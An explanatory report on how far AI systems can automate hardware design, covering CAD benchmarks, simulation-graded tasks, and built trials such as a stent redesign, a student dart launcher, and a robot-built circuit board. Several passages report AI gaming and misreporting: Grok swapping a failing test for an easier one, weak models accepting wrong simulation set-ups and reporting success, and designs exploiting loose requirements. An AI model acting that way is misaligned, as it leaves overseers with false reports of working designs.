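Making design ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.4 times faster. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

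The speed claim is partly right, but the example doesn't make robots the obvious priority. Faster design saves 3.6 months, while doubling the speed of making and testing saves 2.5. Once design takes only 0.4 months, making and testing become the priority, because speeding up design further can save less than two weeks. After both changes, approvals and suppliers take up more than half of the remaining time, and a better designer or robot wouldn't necessarily shorten them.

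Better design can also reduce the physical work. If the five months consist of two rounds of prototypes at 2.5 months each, an AI system that got the pump right the first time would eliminate one round. The project would again take 5.9 months, this time without robots. But if the system relied on a poor simulation and needed three rounds, the project would take 10.9 months, and most of the benefit of fast design would disappear.

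Robots can't speed up everything in the making and testing stage. A 1,000-hour endurance test takes six weeks whether a person or a robot starts it. A company could shorten other parts without robots by paying for overnight machining or hiring a second shift of technicians. Robots would help most if they made prototypes so cheap that the AI system could test many versions at once.

The time one project takes also doesn't determine how many projects a company can finish. An AI system could design 100 pumps at once, and all the pumps would be ready in 8.4 months if enough workshops had spare capacity. If workshops were already busy, the designs would wait in a queue, and the shortage of physical labour would matter much more than it does for a single pump.

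### When a constraint is binding

People who call robotics "the bottleneck" usually mean that it is the constraint whose removal would change the result most. Suppose a forecaster gives these illustrative chances for 2030: 0.8 that AI can design a pump well enough, 0.3 that robots can build and test it, and 0.4 that companies and regulators allow the process to run without human oversight. Suppose also, for now, that the three are independent, so success at one does not change the chances of the others.

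The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.10. If people are allowed to do the building, robots are no longer needed and the chance is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The estimate more than triples because the question changed, with the same assumptions about technology.

To find the binding constraint, the forecaster can make each condition certain in turn:

| Assumption | Robots must build (level 4) | People may build (level 3) |
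|---|---|---|
| Original chances | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Design is certain to be good enough | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Robots are certain to be good enough | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Permission is certain | 0.24 | 0.80 |

On these numbers, the bottleneck is robotics for level 4 and permission for level 3. Someone who thinks design is much harder, perhaps because of the learning claim, would put its chance far below 0.8, and design could then be the bottleneck for both levels.

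The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, since a world in which AI is good at design is more likely to have good robots too. Binder notes that the general methods behind progress in language and vision also work for robot manipulation, and that language models can already control robot arms and fly drones. Karvonen accepts that an automated AI researcher might solve the data problem, either with algorithms that learn from fewer examples or with large amounts of simulated data.

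This link alone changes the answer very little. If the overall chance of capable robots stays at 0.3, the link has its largest effect when they arrive only in worlds where AI can also design the pump. The chance of both is then 0.3, and multiplying by the 0.4 chance of permission gives 0.12 instead of 0.10.

It matters more if the forecaster arrived at 0.3 without considering that AI could speed up robotics research. Suppose the chance of capable robots should be 0.5 if AI masters design and 0.1 if it does not. The overall chance of capable robots then rises from 0.3 to 0.42, and the chance of level 4 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.16.

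The technology may also raise or lower the chance of permission. If a good record with early products raised it to 0.6, the chance of level 4 would be 0.24. If more capable AI alarmed governments and insurers and lowered it to 0.2, the chance of level 4 would be 0.08, which is below the forecaster's original estimate despite the better robots.

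## Controlled tests of AI at mechanical design

The example above assumed a 0.8 chance that AI can design a pump well enough by 2030. Such estimates have some basis, because researchers have tested how well AI systems do several parts of the design work. The researchers give every system the same tasks and score the results by the same rules, so a company cannot show only its best result, as it can in a demonstration.

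### A routine brass part

In April 2025, Karvonen described an informal test that AI models had been failing since GPT-4 came out. The task is to write a detailed plan for machining a slender brass part on a milling machine and a lathe. Most machinists in a prototype workshop would consider the job routine.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to o1-pro and Claude 3.7, could not describe the part correctly. They missed the flat surfaces cut into its round body or described holes it did not have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found most of the main features in about one attempt in four, but it always missed the rounded corners beside the flats, which a machinist needs to know about to choose the right cutter.

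Even when Gemini saw the part fairly accurately, its plans would not have worked. They did not account for the way a slender part bends away from the tool or vibrates against it. Machinists take special care when a part is more than three times as long as it is wide, and this one is more than ten times as long. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested a support that presses on the free end, which could easily bow soft brass. Gemini also tended to propose clamping one end, machining the features near the other end, and then turning the whole clamp 90 degrees to drill the last hole. That hole is in the clamped end, so the clamp would block the drill at any angle.

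This is weak evidence about today's systems because Karvonen used one part, gave no numerical score and judged the plans alone, and developers have since released much stronger models. A result like this can also go out of date quickly. Karvonen had seen almost no improvement for two years in how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models read the part, but then Gemini improved noticeably in a single release. The kinds of error are more informative than the overall failure, because they show that a plan can use the right vocabulary and still be impossible to carry out, and that it takes someone who knows machining to notice.

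Newer benchmarks, which are sets of standard tasks with fixed scoring, mostly use a program instead of a machinist to check designs. This makes them easy to repeat, but the program can check only what someone has worked out how to measure.

### How a program grades a part

A common measure of shape is the overlap between the AI system's part and a reference part. The score is the volume that both parts occupy divided by the volume that at least one occupies. Identical parts score 1, and parts that share no volume score 0.

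This measure penalises errors in small features too lightly. A plate 100 mm square and 10 mm thick has a volume of 100,000 cubic millimetres, and four 6 mm bolt holes through it remove about 1,130 of that. If an AI system leaves the holes out, the overlap is 98,870 divided by 100,000, or 0.99, although the plate cannot be bolted to anything. If the system puts all four holes 10 mm from where they should be, the overlap is slightly lower, at 0.98, even though it got the number and size of the holes right.

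Benchmark designers therefore add other measures. A program can compare named dimensions, such as the diameter of a bore, with the specification. For an assembly, it can check each part's position as well as its shape. For a circuit board, it can check which components are connected to each other.

All these measures need a reference answer. They work well for tasks such as rebuilding a part from a drawing, but poorly for original design, because two good pumps can have quite different shapes. Grading an original design means testing whether it works, usually in a simulation.

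### Correct parts in the wrong places

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,900 CAD programs for parts in 106 industrial families, such as bevel gears, springs and twist drills. It tested more than ten AI models on writing such programs from pictures, editing existing programs, and answering questions about the parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general-purpose model at writing programs from pictures, but its combined score was only 0.318.

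In an online summary of the benchmark, Zhang (2026) explains that the outlines were almost always roughly right, but screw threads and rounded edges were missing and draft angles were zero. A draft angle is the slight taper that lets a moulded part slide out of its mould, so a pump volute without one could look correct on screen but get stuck.

Zhang also thinks editing is the largest part of CAD work and the models' weakest skill. BenchCAD scores an edit by how much of the gap between the old part and the requested part the model closes. For example, if the old part's overlap with the requested part is 0.95 and the edited part's is 0.97, the model has closed 0.02 of a 0.05 gap and scores 0.4. This prevents a model from scoring well by changing nothing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that recent models could do nearly all the simple edits, such as replacing one number, but still struggled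 with edits that combined several changes.

The BenchCAD team released a second version of its benchmark on 12 October 2026, with 100 private tasks of six types. Innovation Post, an Italian trade publication, reports that the tasks include building parts from dimensioned drawings, putting assemblies together and working out the wiring of circuit boards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 0.59 out of 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.41. Astra cost $11 a task on average and typically took 62 minutes, compared with $28 and 224 minutes for Opus 5.5.

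On 3 November, OpenAI reported a score of 0.875 for a newer, unreleased model. If that is correct, the new model missed 0.125 of the available marks, about 70% less than the 0.406 that Astra missed. For its leaderboard, BenchCAD regrades the raw outputs itself and never uses scores that companies report. The 0.875 comes only from OpenAI, so it is provisional, but it suggests that the scores below may soon be out of date.

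The models often shaped a part correctly but put it in the wrong place, and a picture of the whole assembly could still look convincing. Depending on the model, 83–96% of the part types that scored zero had the correct geometry but the wrong position. In one rotating clamp, Astra modelled two possible positions for the 36 jaws and submitted the wrong one, with every jaw 22 mm out of place.

On a circuit board with 101 components, Astra merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply, another supply line and the ground into a single connection, which would cause a short circuit if the board were built. Innovation Post reports that the systems had not run specific checks for short circuits or missing connections.

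The wiring error is probably easier to fix than the jaw error. Ordinary circuit-design software can detect a supply line connected to ground, so an AI system could run that check before submitting its answer. A collision check might not catch the jaw error, because both positions could be free of collisions. Choosing the right one would then require understanding how the clamp closes.

### Strong on drawings, weaker on text

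The CAD company gNucleus AI publishes another benchmark with 100 tasks. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 systems, each an AI model and the agent software that runs it. The systems worked in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and had to produce CAD models that an engineer could edit, with their sketches and construction steps intact.

The benchmark gives each part one score for geometry, *g*, and another for dimensions, *s*, and combines them as 2*gs*/(*g* + *s*). The result is zero if either score is zero, so a good shape cannot make up for wrong dimensions. On a forked connector, two systems got all 44 named dimensions right but scored only 0.265 for geometry, which gave them 0.42 overall. For parts with ten or more dimensions, each wrong or missing one lowers the dimension score by 0.1. Eight systems scored zero for dimensions this way on a plate with 86 dimensions,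 while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got every dimension right.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 61%, and Astra scored 57%. Comparing Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, shows where the progress came from:

| Task | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a text description | 49% | 51% |
| Build a part from text, then change it | 37% | 40% |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 63% | 85% |
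| All 100 tasks | 51% | 61% |

Nearly all the improvement was in reading drawings. This skill is useful because manufacturers have many old parts with drawings but no CAD model, but the design decisions have already been made by the time the system receives a drawing. Chen and colleagues warn that the three groups contain different parts, so the format of the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

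The low scores for changing a part are also weak evidence that editing itself is hard. Across all 13 systems, 22.6% of attempts at building a part from text scored zero, compared with 41.5% of attempts at building a part and then changing it. But the second task requires two CAD models and scores zero if either one does. If each CAD model independently had a 22.6% chance of scoring zero, about 40% of these tasks (1 − 0.774²) would score zero. Having two chances to fail could therefore account for most of the difference. The first BenchCAD and *CADEngBench* (2026) provide better evidence that editing is hard. In the first BenchCAD, every AI model did worse at editing programs than at writing them, and *CADEngBench* found that AI models struggle with edits that affect a part's function.

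Small score differences between systems mean little on a test of 100 tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 3.1 points higher with one agent program than with another, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to 7.3 points. Astra's 0.02 lead over Opus 5.5 on BenchCAD 2.0, another 100-task test, is probably not meaningful either.

Even a perfect score would not mean that a part is ready to manufacture. By default, the program accepts any dimension within 1% of the specified value. For a 50.8 mm bore in one of the tasks, this allows an error of half a millimetre either way, but a bearing can need a fit of a few hundredths of a millimetre. Karlsen-Davies found that even variation within normal tolerances can noticeably change how a pump performs, so parts that pass this benchmark could make a pump that performs very differently from the one the engineer wanted.

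### Testing whether the design works

Simulation can grade an original design without a reference answer. The simplest case is a single part that has to carry a load. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the forces on a part, its fixed supports and the space available, and asked them to design the part with a safety factor between 2 and 5. The safety factor is the stress at which the material starts to deform permanently, divided by the highest stress in the part.

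The agents met the target in 49 of 83 designs (59%) when they could see finite-element simulation results and revise their designs, but in only 6 of 27 (22%) when they could see only pictures of the part. Without the simulation, at least half of each model's designs were stronger than necessary, which is usually safe but wastes material. The models were from the older Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 generations. The group without simulation was small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. Son, Park and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, because they say earlier CAD generators "neither iterate like engineers nor evaluate what engineering requires".

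Mechanisms are harder because their parts must move together. *CAD-bench* has 17 tasks that range from basic solids to threaded parts that must fit each other and gear trains that must work. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, FunCADBench, which covers 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, latches, alarm clocks and coin sorters. Each task specifies what the mechanism must do and leaves the design to the AI system. A simulator then runs the design through the required operations, and the system passes only if everything works and no parts collide.

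Four models had one attempt at each of the 46 tasks, with a limit of three hours. Astra solved 22 and xAI's Grok 4.6 solved 19. Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall but solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. All four models failed the same 12 tasks. When the researchers let Grok try up to eight times and read the records of its earlier attempts, it solved 36.

The researchers also varied the help that Astra and Grok received:

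| Help with the design | Astra (of 46) | Grok (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Prepared tests that report only pass or fail | 0 | 8 |
| Prepared tests with detailed results | 22 | 19 |
| Prepared tests with detailed results, but no images | 20 | 18 |

Astra scored zero partly because it submitted unfinished designs early. Even so, both models did far better when they learned what had gone wrong and by how much. In one case, Fable designed a gripper that passed a short test. In the full test, the object tipped over after the gripper released it, so the second grasp missed and applied no force instead of the required 10 newtons or more. After Fable widened the contact pads and the support and lowered the limit on the input force, the second grasp reached 14.4 newtons.

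A simulator is much less useful to a system that chooses the wrong tests. When Astra had to choose its own tests for an alarm clock, it ran the timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested the whole sequence of setting the alarm, letting it ring and stopping it, and the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever in the finished clock. When a load test of a ratchet screwdriver broke down numerically, Grok replaced it with a short, easier test that left some required functions unchecked.

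The researchers therefore did a good deal of the engineering themselves when they wrote the requirements and a test template for every task in advance. An AI agent then adapted the template to each design. In the final grading that agent was always Astra, so it also assessed its own designs. A fixed program decided whether each design passed, but this grading is still less independent than a test bench.

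FunCADBench gives some evidence against the learning claim, that an engineer's knowledge has to come from acting on the world. Astra and Grok became much better designers when they were given detailed simulation results, without a robot or a prototype, and they hardly needed to see their own designs. But all four models did worst on tasks that depended on contact, such as catching, releasing and sliding. In these situations, an engineer relies on having handled similar parts, and a simulator's simplified friction is most likely to be wrong. Zhang, Huang and colleagues 3D-printed and assembled a few of the designs, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-driven timer, but only as examples, which don't show how often a design that passes in simulation works when built.

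### Redesigning a stent

Engineers often improve an existing part instead of starting from scratch. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag rings that a surgeon expands with a balloon to hold a blood vessel open. Magnesium is much less ductile than the alloys in permanent stents, so expanding the stent can damage the bends in the zigzags. Astra had to reduce the strain in the 60 bends. Its design could not be narrower when expanded, shorten more as it expanded, or use more metal than the original.

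Astra could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model, such as the width of each bend. It could run up to 15 simulations, including one of the original design, and each took about two hours. The score was the strain that only the six worst bends exceeded. Astra lowered it by 32% for $19 in model fees. Three-quarters of that reduction came from its first three designs.

Astra made fewer separate decisions than the figure of 1,650 suggests. It usually divided the bends into two or three families and gave every bend in a family the same shape, so most of its designs can be described with only 27 to 40 numbers. Choosing those families is still an important part of the work, and engineers normally do it themselves before running a conventional optimiser.

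Starostina and colleagues also checked whether Astra was using the simulation results or just its general knowledge of stents. They replayed part of the run and secretly swapped the results between bends. Astra then made 18 predictions about which bends would have the most strain in its next designs. Fourteen of the predicted bends were among the five worst in the false results, and only one was among the five that really were worst. Astra was evidently using the simulation results, although the researchers ran only two replays of each kind.

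For comparison, the team ran Tosca, a commercial optimiser that improves a part by moving the points on its surface in small steps. Tosca lowered the strain by 10% and then made no further progress. When it started from a simple redesign by Astra, the total reduction was 20%. The comparison favours Astra in some ways, because Astra had access to the exact score and limits, while Tosca ran on standard settings with a different stress target and was given only the limit on metal. The team accepts that an expert might get much better results from Tosca. On a smaller problem with only four values to set, a conventional statistical optimiser was competitive with the AI models.

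All of these gains are simulated, and the two-hour simulation left out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto the balloon. The team therefore ran one of Astra's earlier designs through a slower model that includes crimping and damage. The strain was 14% lower than in the original, compared with 25% lower in the two-hour simulation, and the worst spot had 63% less damage. But some things that the two-hour simulation did not measure got worse. The design needed about 16% more force to crimp, the tips of neighbouring bends touched, and damage passed a critical level in 8.6% of the metal, up from 7.0%.

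Before Astra started, people also had to choose the 1,650 values and their permitted ranges, set up the simulation, and define the score and the limits. Each new part would need its own version of this work. The researchers deliberately did not let Astra set up the simulation. When they asked six AI models to set up a much simpler problem with a known answer, five managed it in most of their sessions. The weakest models, however, accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and reported success.

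### Requirements, suppliers and wear

Most of these benchmark tasks, like METR's software tasks, begin after someone has decided what to ask for. FunCADBench comes closest to including that decision because its requests use ordinary language and leave most of the design open, but its tests are fixed.

A bad design can also score well if the requirements are poorly written. In early trials of the stent task, two AI answers made the stent longer, which lowered its shortening as a percentage of its length without helping the patient. The researchers therefore changed the limit to a fixed number of millimetres. The reviewing engineer could notice such a problem at level 2, but at level 3 the company would not find out until later.

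Cost and suppliers hardly appear in these tests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that production cost, manufacturing processes and regulation are part of mechanical design, but they study only function. BenchCAD 2.0 scores shape, position and electrical connections, so a design could get full marks even if no workshop could make it at a reasonable price. When OpenAI employees used Astra to design a small device, the files at first specified tolerances that the available manufacturing processes could not achieve.

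Wear is even harder to simulate. The gripper had to work twice and the clock ran for ten simulated minutes, while a dishwasher pump has to survive years of hot water and detergent. A simulation can predict some kinds of fatigue, but it can account for a seal hardening in a certain detergent only if someone already knows that this happens.

Some other errors should be easier to prevent. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) lists arithmetic slips, wrong units and formulas applied outside their valid range among the mistakes that AI agents make when working unaided. The team has published 33 sets of instructions and programs that make ordinary software do the calculations and attach a check to each result, such as a hand calculation beside a finite-element simulation. This is a sensible remedy, but the team has not yet compared agents with and without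 it.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on who is responsible for the design. At level 2, a system with Astra's scores can already save time, because an engineer can discard a bad answer that took an hour and cost $11. The invented pump forecast required success in eight of ten attempts without any review. Astra solved 48% of the FunCADBench tasks in one attempt each, and Grok reached 78% with up to eight attempts, but extra attempts help only if a reliable test can identify a good design. A company that wants to stop reviewing designs needs to know how often the AI system submits a bad design and reports that it works, which an average score does not show.

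## Trials that ran from a stated need to working hardware

A benchmark task ends when the AI system submits its files. In a few trials since 2023, people or machines then built the design and tested it. There are too few of these trials to estimate the error rate a company would want to know before it stopped reviewing designs. But they cover things benchmarks leave out, such as what happens when a manufacturer tries to make the parts and how much help the AI system gets.

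### ChatGPT's dart launcher

*ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology ran in October 2023. They gave six teams of two people 48 hours and about $30 to build a free-standing device that would fire a foam dart as far as possible. Five of the teams were fifth-year mechanical engineering students who made their own decisions. The sixth was two recent graduates who let ChatGPT decide everything. They told it that they would act as its "arms and feet" and that it should ignore any suggestions they made. The other teams didn't know about this arrangement.

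ChatGPT first recommended a launcher powered by compressed air. It dropped the idea when the graduates reported that they could not connect the pump to the pressure vessel, although the workshop had 3D printers and machine tools that could probably have made an adapter. It then switched to a spring, which bent sideways under compression. ChatGPT correctly identified this as buckling and told the graduates to put the spring inside a tube. The first working version fired the dart 5 metres, and a later one fired it 12 metres.

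The winning students used compressed air and fired their dart 37.7 metres. ChatGPT's launcher came second with 14.8 metres, and the other four teams managed 8.1, 6.6, 5.1 and 0.06 metres. Each team had only one shot, and cold weather affected the rubber and silicone parts in two of the weaker launchers, so the ranking might have been different on a warmer day.

Ege and colleagues wanted the graduates to contribute only labour, but ChatGPT's instructions were often vague, and it took 18 exchanges to get the first spring prototype ready for testing. At one point ChatGPT told the graduates to run ropes through pulleys it had never mentioned. The graduates had to settle some details themselves, so they probably did a little of the engineering. The organisers also intervened once, when the spring launcher stopped improving, by having the graduates express interest in trying another concept. ChatGPT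 then designed a launcher powered by elastic bands, which reached 10 metres but didn't shoot straight, and the team went back to the spring.

But the graduates did hold back their own opinions. They built a motor to pull out the firing pin, even though a person could have pulled it by hand. They told the organisers they were embarrassed that they couldn't tell the other teams whose idea it was.

ChatGPT abandoned one design too early, kept another too long, and had trouble explaining its mechanisms. The lack of a robot did not obviously hold it back, since its two helpers made 15 prototypes in two days. This is some evidence against the execution claim, that an AI system cannot get its designs built without robots. However, a dart launcher is much simpler than a pump, and few companies would give an AI system two engineers who do whatever it asks.

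### OpenAI's voice device

Three years later, OpenAI tried something closer to a commercial product. Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* summarises the account OpenAI published on 3 November 2026. As a side project, two employees set out to make a voice-controlled device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. GPT-6 Astra wrote the functional requirements, designed the case and its internal supports, chose the electronic components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the software. The project tested whether the model could do all this without anyone editing its files directly. The design took less than a week, and a contract manufacturer produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

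Getting the design manufactured took several rounds of revision. OpenAI admits that Astra did not consistently allow for tolerances, manufacturing limits or assembly details. Karvonen would expect these mistakes, because they involve workshop knowledge that people seldom write down. But ordinary dealings with a manufacturer exposed them, so finding them did not require a robot.

It is less clear who worked out the corrections. Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers carried out the revisions. But the article mistakes GPT-6 and Astra for two separate models, so it may not be reliable on such details. Diario TI mentions the revisions without saying who made them.

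The phrase "without direct human edits" fits two different cases. The engineers may have only passed on the manufacturer's complaints and let Astra decide what to change, in which case the model did the engineering with the help that any designer gets from a supplier. Or they may have diagnosed the faults and told Astra what to change, which would mean they were reviewing and correcting its work even if they never edited a file.

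All of these claims come from OpenAI, which sells the model and chose which project to publicise. Infobae calls the device functional, but it is unclear who tested it or against which requirements. There is also no sign that OpenAI plans to sell it, so the manufacturer has shown that it can make a few units but not that it can reliably make thousands.

If the design took seven days and the prototypes took 30, a model that designed the device instantly would have saved less than a fifth of the total time. This fits the claim that physical work limits how much time AI can save, although a contract manufacturer's schedule also includes waiting for parts and for other customers' jobs.

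OpenAI's outside partners use its models more cautiously. Chip Ganassi Racing is testing a process that turns 3D scans of old parts into editable CAD models and drawings, and its engineers check whether each result is accurate and manufacturable. For Mazda, a model generates shapes for the front of a car, simulates the airflow and adjusts them to reduce drag. Mazda's engineers then judge the results on styling and development cost. Both arrangements are at level 2.

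### Jet engines built by students

The MIT jet-engine challenge tested how much AI could help people who did the engineering themselves. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, professors gave 31 undergraduates in seven teams four weeks in the spring of 2026 to design, build and test a small jet engine. The engine had to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust (about 220 to 440 newtons), burn ordinary jet fuel and complete five 60-second runs. The students had practically unlimited use of leading language models, along with professional design software, MIT's machine shops and outside suppliers.

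One team withdrew in the first week, and two tested a complete engine. No one on Fast and Fractured had worked on gas turbines before, and the team relied heavily on AI to compare possible layouts. Its small combustor, the part in which the fuel burns, lit on the first attempt, but in the full engine test the rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized. The winning team, 811 Crew, started its engine, switched it to jet fuel and produced net thrust. MIT AeroAstro gives no thrust figure and does not say whether the engine completed its five runs.

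811 Crew resisted using AI throughout. Its members included mechanical engineers with workshop experience and aerospace engineers who had taken courses on gas turbines. One of them, Elizabeth Tupaj, said AI was good at finding and organising information but "can't do design". Other teams complained that the models invented facts, agreed too readily and understood little about the physical world. A teaching assistant, John Zhang, noticed that students who got poor answers early tended to stop asking, so some teams may have missed help the models could have given later.

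Professor Zolti Spakovszky, one of the organisers, concluded that AI can substantially accelerate hardware engineering. The challenge cannot show this because it had no control group, so nobody knows how far the same students would have got in four weeks without AI. Comparing the teams with one another doesn't help much, since younger students used AI more and performance rose strongly with year of study. Even if AI had helped every team, the heaviest users could have done worst because they knew least. A better test would assign teams of similar experience at random to work with or without AI.

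The professors also helped more than the rules might suggest. They reviewed each team's progress every week, and Spakovszky gave hints as questions, such as whether a team knew what a rabbet fit was. In this joint, a shoulder on one part sits in a recess on another and keeps the two centred, which is useful in a machine whose rotor must not touch its housing. A student could ask a language model to explain the term, but the professor had already noticed that the design needed this joint.

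Physical work caused the longest delays. Spakovszky said that manufacturing, not design or analysis, set the pace. Supplier problems delayed Fast and Fractured week after week. The students used AI to search for suppliers, but the firms it found had no relationship with the teams and no interest in their tight schedule. The suppliers that delivered were ones that team members knew personally.

Robots might have machined and assembled parts faster in MIT's own workshops, but a supplier with a full order book would still have had little reason to put a student project first. An AI system that orders parts for a company could have the same difficulty until suppliers see it as a good customer.

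Without knowing why the rotor seized, it is also impossible to say whether AI contributed to the failure. A rotor can touch its housing because the designer left too small a gap, someone machined a part inaccurately, or the parts expanded as they got hot.

### A circuit board built and tested by its designer

The Georgia circuit-board agent is the only one of these AI systems that also did the physical work. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, made an electronic filter at the University of Georgia. The MIT challenge of the same name is an unrelated project.

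A person asked for a notch filter, a circuit that removes one frequency from a signal and leaves the others alone, to remove the 60-hertz hum of American mains electricity. The agent turned the request into numerical requirements, including a reduction of at least 40 decibels at 60 hertz, which cuts the hum to a hundredth of its original amplitude or less. It chose a standard circuit of resistors and capacitors that removes the frequency 1/(2π*RC*). With a resistance *R* of 26,400 ohms and a capacitance *C* of 100 nanofarads, that is 60.3 hertz.

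The agent then rehearsed the process in a simulation of its workbench, which it had built from 3D scans and the manufacturers' CAD models. It found five mistakes this way before using any material. In one, the printer would have tested its ink flow by drawing lines across the circuit. In another, the test plan had no measurement between 56.2 and 68.1 hertz, so it would have missed the deepest part of the notch and rejected a good board. The agent might then have redesigned a circuit that already worked.

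The person read the finished plan and approved it in one typed sentence. A robot arm carried the board between a printer that drew the circuit in silver ink, a machine that placed the components, and the test equipment. The arm also changed the printer's tools eight times. The run took 2 hours 39 minutes. The arm worked for 33 minutes of that time, and heating and cooling took 93 minutes. These times exclude the design and the rehearsal, which the agent had finished before the person approved the plan.

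The agent handled two faults during the run. When the printer failed to recognise a tool, the agent had the arm remove and refit it. When a control in the printer's software stopped responding, the agent checked the circuit's position, found it within 0.2 millimetres of the target and carried on. Nobody touched the bench, although a person stood beside the emergency stop throughout, as the laboratory's safety rules require.

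The agent had written its own tests before building the board, and the board failed one of them:

| Test | Limit | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency with the greatest reduction | 59 to 61 hertz | 60.29 hertz | Pass |
| Reduction at 60 hertz | At least 40 decibels | 50.6 decibels | Pass |
| Change to the signal far from 60 hertz | At most 0.6 decibels | 1.29 decibels at 1 hertz; 0.16 at 10,000 hertz | Fail |
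| Upper and lower edges of the notch | Within 10% of the design | Within about 4% | Pass |

This board did not meet its requirements, because the agent's own rule was that a board must pass all four tests. A 1 hertz signal lost about 14% of its amplitude, and the limit was about 7%. The failure is fairly small. It is reassuring that the agent reported it despite having written the tests, because an AI system that sets its own requirements could choose ones that its design is sure to meet.

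The agent traced the problem to the test instruments, which drew more current from the filter than it had assumed. It had expected them to load the circuit like a 909-kilohm resistor, but the measurements fitted about 340 kilohms. According to Zhou and colleagues, the extra load could come from current leaking across the board or from a 500-kilohm path to ground listed in one instrument's documentation. That path in parallel with the assumed 909 kilohms gives about 320 kilohms, close to the measured value, so the agent probably overlooked the figure in the documentation.

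This is relevant to the learning claim, which is that an AI system must act on the world to acquire an engineer's knowledge. The agent did learn something from the measurement that its simulation had missed. But if the manual explains the discrepancy, the agent would have avoided the error by reading it more carefully.

In its next design, the agent divided every resistance by ten and multiplied every capacitance by ten. This kept *RC* and the removed frequency the same, but made the load's effect much smaller. The agent's simulation predicted that the new board would pass, but nobody had built it when Zhou and colleagues wrote their paper. They therefore showed that the agent could use a measurement to choose its next design, but not that the new board was better. They also doubt that the agent's analysis and new design are perfect, and compare its work to that of "a capable newcomer".

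Before this first complete run, the agent wrote the software that controls the machines and designed the fixtures that hold the boards. Zhou and colleagues do not say how long this took or how much people helped. Each new arm movement had first run at reduced speed with a person at the emergency stop, so the agent had already practised parts of the complete run on the real bench.

The bench was also well suited to a robot arm. The board had 14 surface-mounted components and no holes to drill. It travelled in a carrier with tabs for the gripper, and other machines did the delicate work of printing and placing. The board needed nothing like the gluing and sealing that Turgul's pump did. Level 4 may therefore not require a robot with skilled hands if standard machines can make the product.

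One run is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that completes only 20% of its runs could still complete its first. Zhou and colleagues expect the system to handle other circuits once it has circuit models and tests for them, but they have not yet shown this.

### Chips and trustworthy simulation

Making a chip is slow and expensive, so chip designers rely on simulation much more than mechanical engineers can, which makes chips a useful comparison. OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the company's engineers set the goal and guided the models throughout. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the team averaged fewer than 100 people and that the chip company Broadcom helped mainly with physical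 design and manufacturing.

In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) claimed that the chip went from design to production in nine months. That period runs from the first code describing the circuits to when the finished design went to the factory. From the initial architecture to the first chip, the project took almost 20 months. Ho says the nine-month part usually takes 18 months to two years, but a talented team with plenty of money might have beaten that without AI.

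The models' own contribution is easier to measure. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut circuit area by about 13% in one of the chip's main units and 10% in another. The changes worked in the finished chips. OpenAI also helped AMD improve parts of its next flagship graphics chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI calls this a year of progress in less than five months, and AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture. Tom's Hardware notes in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that OpenAI does not say whether it used unmodified models, so engineers elsewhere may not get the same results from the public versions.

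The AMD model could safely try many changes because it used Synopsys design software to check that each rewritten circuit still behaved like the original. Because digital circuits work with ones and zeros, software can often prove that two of them will always give the same output, but it cannot prove that a new pump seal will last as long as the old one.

Even chip designers learn from the finished product. The second version of Jalapeño reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance than the first for the same power. When the first chips arrived in May 2026, engineers used AI models to write software for them. Infobae reports that on one test, the software went from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical top speed in about 40 hours. The models could improve it so quickly because a computer can run a program on a chip and measure its speed within moments, without anyone having to glue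 or align parts between attempts.

However, good simulation does not help if the requirements leave something out. OpenAI also had five models design two small processors from written requirements, which is closer to starting from a need. It tested the results only in simulation. All five models scored higher on this task than when they improved the existing processors. But OpenAI notes that the models could leave out features that the speed test did not reward, such as extra instructions. A design could also be up to 16 times the original area before it scored zero. A customer who needed the missing features, or who had to pay for that much silicon, might prefer the slower original.

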